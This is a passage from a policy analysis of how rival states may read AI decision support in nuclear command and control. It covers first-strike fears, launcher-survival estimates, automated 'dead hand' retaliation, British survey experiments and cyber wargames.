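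The same software can serve both warning and targeting. A warning officer wants to know whether an object over the Arctic is a missile and where it will land, while a targeting officer wants to know whether an object in a forest is a missile launcher and where it will be in 20 minutes. Both tasks require the program to merge images with radar data, classify an object, ignore decoys and project a path, so improvements made for one officer tend to help the other. The two uses differ in which region the sensors cover and who receives the output, but a rival cannot see from outside who receives it.

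Critics of Jervis's approach have long objected that almost any weapon can serve attack or defence. A tank can do both, but its range, weight and position still limit what its owner can do with it. The argument over whether a Pershing II could reach Moscow was about the missile's range, a physical quantity that better intelligence could have established. What a state can do with a data-fusion program depends on the program's error rates, data feeds and links to weapons, and a rival may never learn any of these.

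How much this matters depends on Jervis's other condition. A state whose submarines are safe from attack can tolerate doubt about what a rival's software is for, but one with a few dozen mobile launchers and poor air defences cannot. Some governments may therefore see a serious threat in an American program that others find only mildly puzzling.

### How much should a pledge change a rival's mind?

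Governments often respond to such doubts with statements, usually promises that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much such a promise should change a sceptic's belief. All numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system supports planning for a first strike (the "hostile" case) and an 80% chance that it does not (the "benign" case). It expects a benign state to pledge human control with probability 90%. A hostile state has nearly as much reason to make the pledge, because talk is cheap and silence would attract attention, so the rival puts that probability at 80%. Once the pledge arrives, the rule gives:

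P(hostile | pledge) = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 0.18

In 1,000 such cases, the state would be hostile in 200 and benign in 800. The pledge would come from 160 of the hostile states and 720 of the benign ones. Since 160 of the 880 states that pledge would be hostile, the pledge lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile from 20% to about 18%.

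The pledge does little to change a rival's suspicion because both types of state are likely to make it. The effect depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is 80 to 90, close to even. The table applies the same rule to other observations, each time starting from a suspicion of 20%.

| What the rival observes | Chance if benign | Chance if hostile | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
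| A pledge of human control | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| No pledge | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Purchase of faster data-fusion software | 70% | 90% | 24% |
| The pledge and the purchase together | 63% | 72% | 22% |
| A step that hostile states usually refuse | 90% | 20% | 5% |

On these numbers, withholding the pledge raises the rival's suspicion much more than making it lowers suspicion. The effect shrinks if the rival can think of innocent reasons for silence, such as a wish to keep the pledge as a bargaining chip. If a state makes the pledge but also makes an ordinary software purchase, suspicion can end up slightly higher than it was at the start. That row assumes that the two observations are independent once the state's type is fixed. Repeated pledges would not be independent in this way, because a state willing to lie once will probably lie again, so a tenth pledge adds almost nothing to the first.

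Analysts must choose the probabilities they put into the rule, and much of the disagreement between rivals is about those choices. In the software example, an analyst who believes that a peaceful state would have little use for the software might put the probability of such a state buying it at 10% instead of 70%. The same purchase would then raise suspicion from 20% to 69%, with no error in the arithmetic. KGB headquarters reasoned similarly when it treated NATO's interest in better crisis communications as a sign of attack. Jervis had described this habit in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), arguing that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe.

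## Reading AI decision support as preparation for a first strike

A rival may read an AI upgrade as part of a plan for a *disarming first strike*, an attack that destroys so much of its nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Software bought for better warning could also help find hidden missiles. Specialists dispute whether any state could carry out such a strike, but the rival's fear depends more on what it believes about its own chances of survival.

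### From data fusion to a disarming strike

Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on submarines and on road-mobile launchers, which are large trucks that survive by moving and hiding. An attacker already knows where their missile silos are but would have to search for the submarines and trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed that search in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Machine learning models could sort through this backlog, and engineers could train them on public photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing.

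Faster processing matters because a launcher keeps moving after a sensor has seen it. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead lands 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the delay falls to six minutes, the area shrinks to about 50 square kilometres. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker would blanket the area with nuclear warheads, so cutting the delay to a fifth could cut the number of warheads needed by a factor of about 25. (A real launcher mostly keeps to roads, which makes both areas smaller.)

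Adaptive targeting would turn these sightings into aim points. Saltini and colleagues expect that AI might even prepare technical firing solutions for officers to approve. After a strike, the software would use satellite and aircraft data on the damage to revise the target list. A retaliating state needs these capabilities because some of its targets will have moved, but a state striking first also needs them to aim at moving launchers and then find the ones it missed. Human approval does not ease the fear of a first strike, since people can approve one.

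After a first strike, missile defence could stop the few surviving missiles, which is why Cold War theorists wanted to limit both missile defence and counterforce weapons. The superpowers limited missile defence in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts. The United States is now pursuing a missile defence programme called Golden Dome. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) likens it to a 1980s plan to station interceptors in space.

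Each of these purchases has a defensive purpose. But a rival that sees a state acquire new satellites, targeting software and interceptors at the same time may conclude that the upgraded command system is meant to coordinate them in an attack.

American policy gives this conclusion some support. According to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the United States keeps a role for *damage limitation*, or destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they can do. Foreign analysts can also read what American military writers recommend. A 2006 study from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, called for persistent surveillance, more emphasis on pre-emption, and a joint community "responsible for hunting and destroying ground-mobile ballistic missile launchers". The Foreign Policy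 Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compared the search for launchers to the way Uber sends cars to districts where it expects demand. A suspicious reader could treat both texts as statements of intent, although neither was government policy.

The same workshop summary contains evidence against the first-strike reading. It says Washington had not changed its strategic posture in response to Russia's new weapons or China's build-up, and warns that Moscow and Beijing may take this as a sign of American decline. A government that thinks its rival is passive is less likely to see new software as part of a plan to attack.

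### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability q. Assume for now that the outcomes are independent, so losing one launcher doesn't change the odds for the others. On average, 100 × (1 − q) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is q¹⁰⁰. The last two columns of the table add a missile defence with an 80% chance of stopping each surviving missile. The numbers are invented for illustration.

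| q | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Average missiles that get past the defence | Chance that none gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | Practically zero | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers would still face five missiles on average, and almost certainly at least one. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.9% against each launcher. With the missile defence, an attacker with a 95% chance against each launcher has the same 37% chance of escaping retaliation as an attacker with a 99% chance and no defence. A rival may therefore worry about targeting software and interceptors together even if neither would threaten it alone.

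Better software can raise q, the chance that an attack destroys a given launcher, by only a limited amount. The attacker must find the launcher, the launcher must still be close enough to be destroyed when the warhead lands, and the warhead must work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, q is about 0.86 and about 14% of launchers survive. If AI makes the search perfect but changes nothing else, q rises to about 0.90 and about 10% survive.

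The defending state does not know q, so its fear depends on its estimate. Suppose q is actually 0.5. The defender's analysts are 90% confident of this, but they see a 10% chance that secret software has raised q to 0.99. They still expect about 45 launchers to survive on average. But their estimate of the chance of losing every launcher rises from practically zero to 3.7%, almost entirely because of the suspected software, even though the attacker's forces have not changed.

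The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a single cause can expose many launchers at once. For example, an attacker might break the code that all of them use to report their positions. States put missiles on land and at sea partly so that no one breakthrough can threaten both. Pimpale argues that a single network of radar satellites could search for both launchers and submarines, which would weaken this protection. A shared cause can also hurt the attacker, since a decoy that fools its software in one place may fool it everywhere.

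Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's tracking works well, giving a q of 0.99, and a 10% chance that decoys and jamming reduce q to 0.59 for the whole force. The average q is still 0.95, and an average of five launchers still survive. But the chance that none survives is now 33%, compared with 0.6% if the outcomes were independent. There is also a 10% chance that the attack leaves about 41 launchers, a result that would be practically impossible with independent outcomes. Correlation therefore gives the defender more reason to fear total loss, but it also exposes the attacker to a disastrous failure.

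### Can AI find launchers and submarines?

An attacker could find a launcher and still fail to destroy it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time, pass the positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved. A launcher could drive away during a land-based missile's 30-minute flight, even if the attacker knew the launcher's exact position at the moment of firing. Missiles fired from nearby submarines would leave less time. Pimpale estimates that they could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes on a low trajectory. In that time, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move to anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres.

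Defenders also have cheap ways to hide. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, dummy launchers, and short moves between tunnels or bridges. In a war, defenders could also attack the satellites. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But Li also found that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large.

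Li's study is nearly 20 years old, and sensors are improving. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Radar works at night and through cloud, both of which have traditionally helped launchers hide. More satellites would leave fewer gaps in coverage, and AI could process the images faster. Decoys and netting would still cause errors, so whether launchers can stay hidden depends on how quickly each side adapts.

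Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide under water, according to Winter-Levy. AI might help by combining weak evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and might detect submarines down to 200 metres. However, he accepts that radar reveals wakes only in some conditions, that lidar needs clear weather, and that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously.

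*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the drones' small size, limited power and poor underwater communications would make it difficult for them to track submarines in real time. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors, as well as advances in AI, batteries and electronics. The attacker would also have almost no room for error, since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

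The Cold War record suggests that an advantage in tracking submarines can appear and then shrink. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. This advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the Soviet Union reduced the danger from the mid-1970s with new intercontinental-range missiles, which let its submarines patrol protected waters near home instead of crossing American barriers.

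Forecasts of how long missile submarines will remain reliable depend heavily on research continuing at a familiar pace. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and it does not show that the physics allows such progress.

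AI may also help the side hiding its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks likewise suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". If a defender learns which features a classifier uses to identify targets, it can build decoys with those features.

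Pimpale makes the strongest opposing case, which is mainly economic. He argues that a disarming strike has been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then build satellites and interceptors more cheaply than its rival could build missiles. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration about another 21%. But even if AI made both free, costs would fall only two- to threefold, to between 31% and 51% of the present total. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale expects but the accounts do not establish.

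### Why doubts about feasibility do not remove the fear

The evidence favours those who doubt that a complete disarming strike will be possible in the near term. But when both sides are unsure about q, a cautious attacker has reason to assume a low value and a cautious defender a high one. The attacker's planners might assume 0.8, expect 20 missiles to survive and advise against a strike, while the defender's planners might assume 0.99 and expect one to survive. Deterrence would hold, but the defender would still fear a first strike. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, wrote that automation may enable better counterforce operations "or more likely yet, be seen to enable" them.

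Software also makes it hard for a defender to know when its position has worsened. A defender can watch another state launch satellites or lay thousands of undersea sensors, and it has years to respond. But if that state gets more out of data it already collects, Winter-Levy warns, other states may not know that anything has changed. A defender that sees no new American hardware therefore cannot be sure that q is the same as last year.

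The level of q that should worry a defender depends on what the attacker would count as success. Many academics think that an attacker gains little unless it can destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons, because even a few surviving warheads would devastate the attacker's cities. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If American leaders accept the damage-limitation view, a rival has reason to worry about a q well below 0.99. Even if it expects no attack, it may fear that Washington would make bolder threats in a crisis. Andropov similarly worried that the Americans wanted to declare "checkmate" without fighting.

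Political restraint makes a first strike less likely than military calculations alone might suggest. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system that appeared to have located every Chinese weapon, especially since nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Pimpale replies that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral objection to a strike. A defender also has to plan for future American leaders, whose caution it cannot predict.

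A defender planning for the worst case could respond in several ways. If losses are independent, doubling its force to 200 launchers cuts the chance of losing them all at a q of 0.99 from 37% to 13%. More launchers of the same kind would help much less if one breakthrough could expose them all. A defender that fears such a breakthrough has more reason to invest in weapons that hide in a different way, or to prepare to launch before an attack arrives.

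## Reading AI adoption as a surrender of human control

A government that trusts its missiles to survive a first strike may still fear a rival's AI because it believes nobody on the other side would stop a launch in a crisis. The rival might have built a system that launches automatically, or its leader might still give the order but approve whatever the software recommends.

Automation bias makes it plausible that a leader would defer to an AI. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes a study of pilots who told researchers they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it without any, then told the researchers that there had been other evidence. Petrov, by contrast, doubted the 1983 alarm partly because the early-warning radars had not picked up any missiles. Political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that "the Petrov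 of the future" might not use his judgement, or might not be there at all.

Full automation is harder to believe, but it has a partial precedent in Perimeter, and people under pressure find it tempting. In many of the nuclear crisis wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider runs, players who feared losing command of their forces wanted algorithms to decide when to retaliate, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The games are short and stressful, and players rarely explained how such a system would work, so the results are weak evidence of what governments would build. But they help explain why a rival might take the possibility seriously.

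### Why a state might give up control on purpose

A state that threatens a nuclear-armed opponent has trouble being believed, because carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make such a threat plausible, one of which is to bind oneself irrevocably. A machine that launches without human approval would bind a state in this way.

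The economist Schelling (1980) worked out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion, the companion will not believe him. If he rocks the boat, the companion has to take the danger seriously, because even the man rocking it cannot be sure it will stay upright. Schelling's purest example was a "little black box" that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner shows the opponent that nobody can stop the box until the opponent meets the owner's demands.

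The threatened chance of war can be small. Suppose state A demands a concession from state B. If B gives in, A gains 1 and B gets 0. If B refuses and nothing happens, A gets 0 and B gains 1. War costs A an amount Y and costs B an amount X. If refusal leads to war with probability p, B does better by giving in when:

0 > (1 − p) − pX, which means p > 1 / (1 + X)

If war would cost B 99 times as much as the concession is worth, any chance of war above 1% is enough.

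Schelling also allowed for accidents. A dog that is quicker to bite intruders may also be quicker to bite innocent visitors, and a launch system may behave the same way. He assumed that the chance of war even if B complies is a fixed fraction, a, of the chance of war if B refuses. The threat is then worth making only if:

(1 − ap) − apY > 0, which means p < 1 / (a(1 + Y))

The table uses invented numbers, with X and Y both set at 99 and a at 0.1.

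| Chance of war if B refuses | Chance of war if B gives in | B's choice | Average result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | Refuses | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0.2% | Gives in | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1% | Gives in | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | Gives in | −9 |

In this example, a system that is certain to launch if B refuses makes the most believable threat but gives A the worst result. B might therefore doubt that a sensible government would build one. Whether it looks sensible to A's leaders, though, depends on how reliable they think their software is. If they put a at 0.001 instead of 0.1, certain launch appears to be worth 0.9 to them. Leaders who overrate their software would be the most tempted to automate, and a rival cannot easily tell how much they trust it.

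The threat works only because compliance removes most of the danger. If an automated system were always switched on and might misfire whatever B did, the risk of a misfire would give B no reason to make concessions. B would have to live with that risk or try to reduce it some other way.

Schelling added that a state can pose this kind of threat "whether we realize it or not", because ordinary precautions in a crisis also raise the chance of accidental war. By the same reasoning, a government might install AI only to improve its warning of an attack and still lead a rival to think the next crisis would be harder to control.

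### Testing automated threats on the British public and MPs

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. They ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance. The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ends. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member.

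An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gives more detail on the three kinds of threat:

- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, with human control:** Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so.
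- **Explicit and automated:** Putin makes the same threat, but says that Russian AI will launch automatically if the warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Everyone read the ambiguous threat, then about half read one explicit threat and the rest read the other. The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and was meant to be a harder test. It omitted a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, and the matching sentence about Putin in the human-controlled version. The third study, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because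 the sample was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Outcome | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
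| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of respondents who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. But between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing it under either explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some of these supporters thought Russia was bluffing and that Britain's treaty duty to defend Estonia also mattered.

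Simply mentioning nuclear weapons also had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of the first sample thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56% did. MPs' average estimate rose from 34.3% after the ambiguous threat to 38.5% after the human-controlled one, and automating the threat raised it almost no further.

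The researchers had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the first study it had no significant effect on any of these, probably because any explicit nuclear threat already pushed the answers close to their limits. A state that has already decided to make an explicit threat might therefore face few extra political consequences for automating it.

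### Why MPs and the public differed

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, though they admit that the average MP is far from an expert. MPs may also have more faith that a government would test such a system before switching it on, which would explain why they did not expect more accidents. The milder wording cannot fully explain the difference, since it still raised the public's expectations of nuclear use in the second study. The design may also matter, because an MP who had just answered 40% for one threat may have felt some pressure to give a similar answer for the other.

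It is harder to explain why MPs became less willing to cross the red line when they thought nuclear use no more likely. One suggestion is that they were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person avoids even a small chance of an infinite loss. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at almost 40% for both threats, so by that logic they had an equally strong reason to back down from either. The explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty about the odds in itself.

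Another suggestion is that MPs thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. This fits the first public study, in which, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the expected chance of nuclear use explained just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. Something other than credibility therefore probably influenced the public as well.

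The MP result is also statistically fragile. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time, and the researchers tested three outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. The second public study, with about nine times as many people, did not find a significant effect on the same question. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarises the findings as showing that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down, but the evidence from MPs supports only the willingness to back down.

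The main limit in applying these experiments to AI decision support is that they tested an automated launch system that Putin had announced and intelligence agencies had confirmed, so respondents did not have to guess what the software did. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated threat needs only some chance of being real to have an effect, but they did not vary that chance. They also did not test AI used for warning or targeting, which they leave to later research.

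### The argument for an American automated system

The best-known public case for automated retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Bombers took hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. If an enemy thought it could destroy American command before a president acted, deterrence might fail.

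They considered three other remedies, all of which had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming, or place missiles near its rivals' borders to frighten them into arms control. In their fourth option, a president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. They acknowledged that AI "is no panacea" and said that their main concern was the lack of time rather than any particular solution.

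In a later, more specific article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) proposed that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data quickly and show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, in the hope of encouraging restraint.

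Proponents of an automatic mode argue that it would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. But the launch would still be automated, since the software would determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it matched. A false alarm could lead to a launch that the president never intended.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed that the threat had changed so much. Hypersonic glide vehicles can manoeuvre, but over long distances they are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles and so give leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone cannot reach command centres far inland. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but the United States has faced it for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so destroying the capital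 would not prevent retaliation.

Horowitz, in an argument similar to Field's, said that a country with a secure second-strike capability can cope with faster attacks because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting an enemy's first strike and many American deaths. But automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight. Its main military advantages would be launching silo-based missiles before they were destroyed and getting an order out even if the president was dead.

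The reliability of the software is the harder problem, partly because engineers can train it only on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin argue that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising a missile's heat. That data could help identify a single launch, but it cannot show what a large attack would look like after an enemy has jammed or destroyed some of the sensors. O'Brien notes that a computer playing the board game Go always receives the correct positions of the pieces, whereas a warning system in a war might receive false data or none.

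As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would use several algorithms of different designs and call in a person if the algorithms' results differed. If three algorithms each misclassified one harmless event in 100 as an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in a million such events. But if all three were trained on the same flawed simulation, they might be wrong together almost once in 100 events. Calling in a person would also bring back the delay the system is meant to remove, and in the most confusing cases.

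O'Brien proposed cheaper ways to keep command working, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed. Like automatic retaliation, a letter fixes a decision in advance, but a commander still has to judge whether the government has been destroyed and carry out the order. These measures address most of what Lowther and McGiffin fear without relying on software to interpret an attack correctly. The argument for automatic retaliation is therefore weak for a country with submarines at sea, though it would be stronger for a state that could lose its whole force in minutes.

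### When a rival might confuse support with launch

In the proposed two-mode system, only a setting that Moscow could not see would separate AI decision support from automated launch, so a rival could easily confuse the two. Even if Washington built a system only for decision support, Moscow might suspect a hidden automatic mode, especially since Air University, an Air Force education centre, has carried the original proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, on its website. The posting does not make the proposal government policy, but a suspicious foreign analyst might treat it as semi-official.

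Silence about automation gives a rival only partial reassurance. A state that wants to coerce an opponent with an automated threat has to reveal it. Field illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine deters no one because its owners kept it secret. Silence is therefore some evidence that a state is not attempting this kind of coercion. But it does not rule out a system meant only to guarantee retaliation, like Perimeter, which can work in secret.

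Short decision times further blur the distinction between automated launch and human control. Suppose a warning system has a 2% chance of falsely reporting an attack during a crisis. With automated launch, the chance of a mistaken launch is also 2%. A leader with the final say lowers it to 1.8% by rejecting 10% of false reports, or to 0.2% by rejecting 90%. A rival that expects the leader to have only a few minutes may assume a figure close to 1.8%, and so find little reassurance in the leader's having the final say.

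The two arrangements differ much more as threats. With decision support, a leader who believes the software's report of an attack can still decide that retaliation would be suicidal. In the Estonia scenario, the warning system could be right that NATO aircraft had crossed the line, and Putin would still have to decide whether to risk Russia's destruction. Automated launch removes that choice. A rival that understands this would worry more about accidents after its opponent adopted decision support, but would have little reason to find the opponent's deliberate threats more believable. The British experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether decision support would help a state coerce its rivals.

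This confusion may be worst when the technology is new. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) thought AI in nuclear command might be destabilising early on and become safer as people learned to use it. However, a state's officers learn through daily use and testing that foreign governments cannot see, so rivals could still fear a loss of human control long after the officers had learned when to overrule the software.

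## Reading AI as a weakness that can be attacked

A rival may also conclude that AI makes an opponent's command system easier to penetrate or mislead, and prepare to exploit that weakness. The opponent can foresee this and may start to doubt its own warnings or its ability to retaliate, even if nobody has interfered with the system.

An attacker might break into the network to copy information or cause disruption. It might also deceive the sensors from outside, for example with decoys, or corrupt the data that the software learns from or works on. Older programs share these weaknesses, but a machine-learning model's reasoning is harder to check, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed.

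In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the nuclear policy analyst Acton (2020) gives Stuxnet as an example of false data. This malicious software, reportedly American and Israeli, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators reassuring readings. But Acton doubts that anyone could shut down a nuclear command system permanently. Nuclear states probably have several overlapping systems, and with enough time they could send orders without electronics. Acton thinks a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button".

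### Why the owner's fear matters

A government can react dangerously to an attack that has not happened. A false suspicion of hacking may never be disproved, unlike a false report of incoming missiles, which is disproved when none arrive. Acton points out that a well-hidden cyberattack might be discovered only when a launch order failed to get through. A government that finds nothing wrong therefore cannot be sure its system is safe.

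Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning centre has an ordinary fault on 2% of days and that a cyberattack would cause a visible fault half the time. In peacetime, officials put the chance of a cyberattack on any given day at 0.1%, and a fault raises it to about 2%. In a crisis they start from 5%, and the same fault raises it to about 57%. A day without faults lowers the crisis figure only to 2.6%. Operators may also prefer to blame hackers for a fault that would otherwise be their own responsibility. AI could add to the confusion, because a model can give a strange answer to unfamiliar data even when nothing has broken and nobody has interfered.

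Technicians may also mistake spying for an attack, when the spy's government may only have wanted to check that no attack was coming. Even if they establish that the intruder's software only copies data, the intruder could use the same opening to do damage later. A state that discovers a spy in its network also knows that its defences have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether camouflage has hidden its launchers from satellites.

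Fear of hacking can lead a government to weaken its own safeguards. Acton suggests that it might predelegate launch authority to more officers, or remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case an intruder used them to block an authorised one.

### The 580-player wargame

The best experimental evidence on these fears comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023). Over about two years, they ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Venues included the US Naval War College, a nuclear weapons laboratory and several universities, and some sessions took place in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons.

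Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faces an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in one of Our State's border regions, claims the region and hints that it might use nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Some teams played only the first scenario. Each team wrote a response plan for each scenario it played, and the players then explained their choices in surveys.

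The researchers randomly assigned each team an *exploit*, a *vulnerability*, both, or neither. A team with an exploit had secret access to Other State's NC3 that would probably stop that state from launching, for an unknown length of time. A team with a vulnerability learned that Other State had the same kind of access to the team's own NC3.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
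|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario did, and all nine had an exploit. About half of all teams had one, so if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is well under 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence because it amounts to only two or three teams.

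The exploit encouraged wider attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on a cyberattack, 19 combined a cyberattack with other military action, and only four planned military action alone. Many players thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis than an air strike, partly because Other State might not know who was responsible.

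Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost equally uncertain, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. This explanation is debatable for teams that had an exploit, since their briefing told them it would probably work. About 30% of teams without an exploit still included a cyberattack on Other State's NC3 in their second plan, and the explanation fits those teams better.

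Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Several said this was because they were not sure their weapons would work. Vulnerability did not produce the rush to strike first that many scholars had predicted.

Some vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without the compromised network. One gave lower-level commanders authority to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Another would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams accepted a greater risk of accidental launch to make retaliation more certain. Schneider and colleagues quote individual plans as evidence, so it is hard to tell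 how common such choices were.

### From a disabled launch to corrupted data

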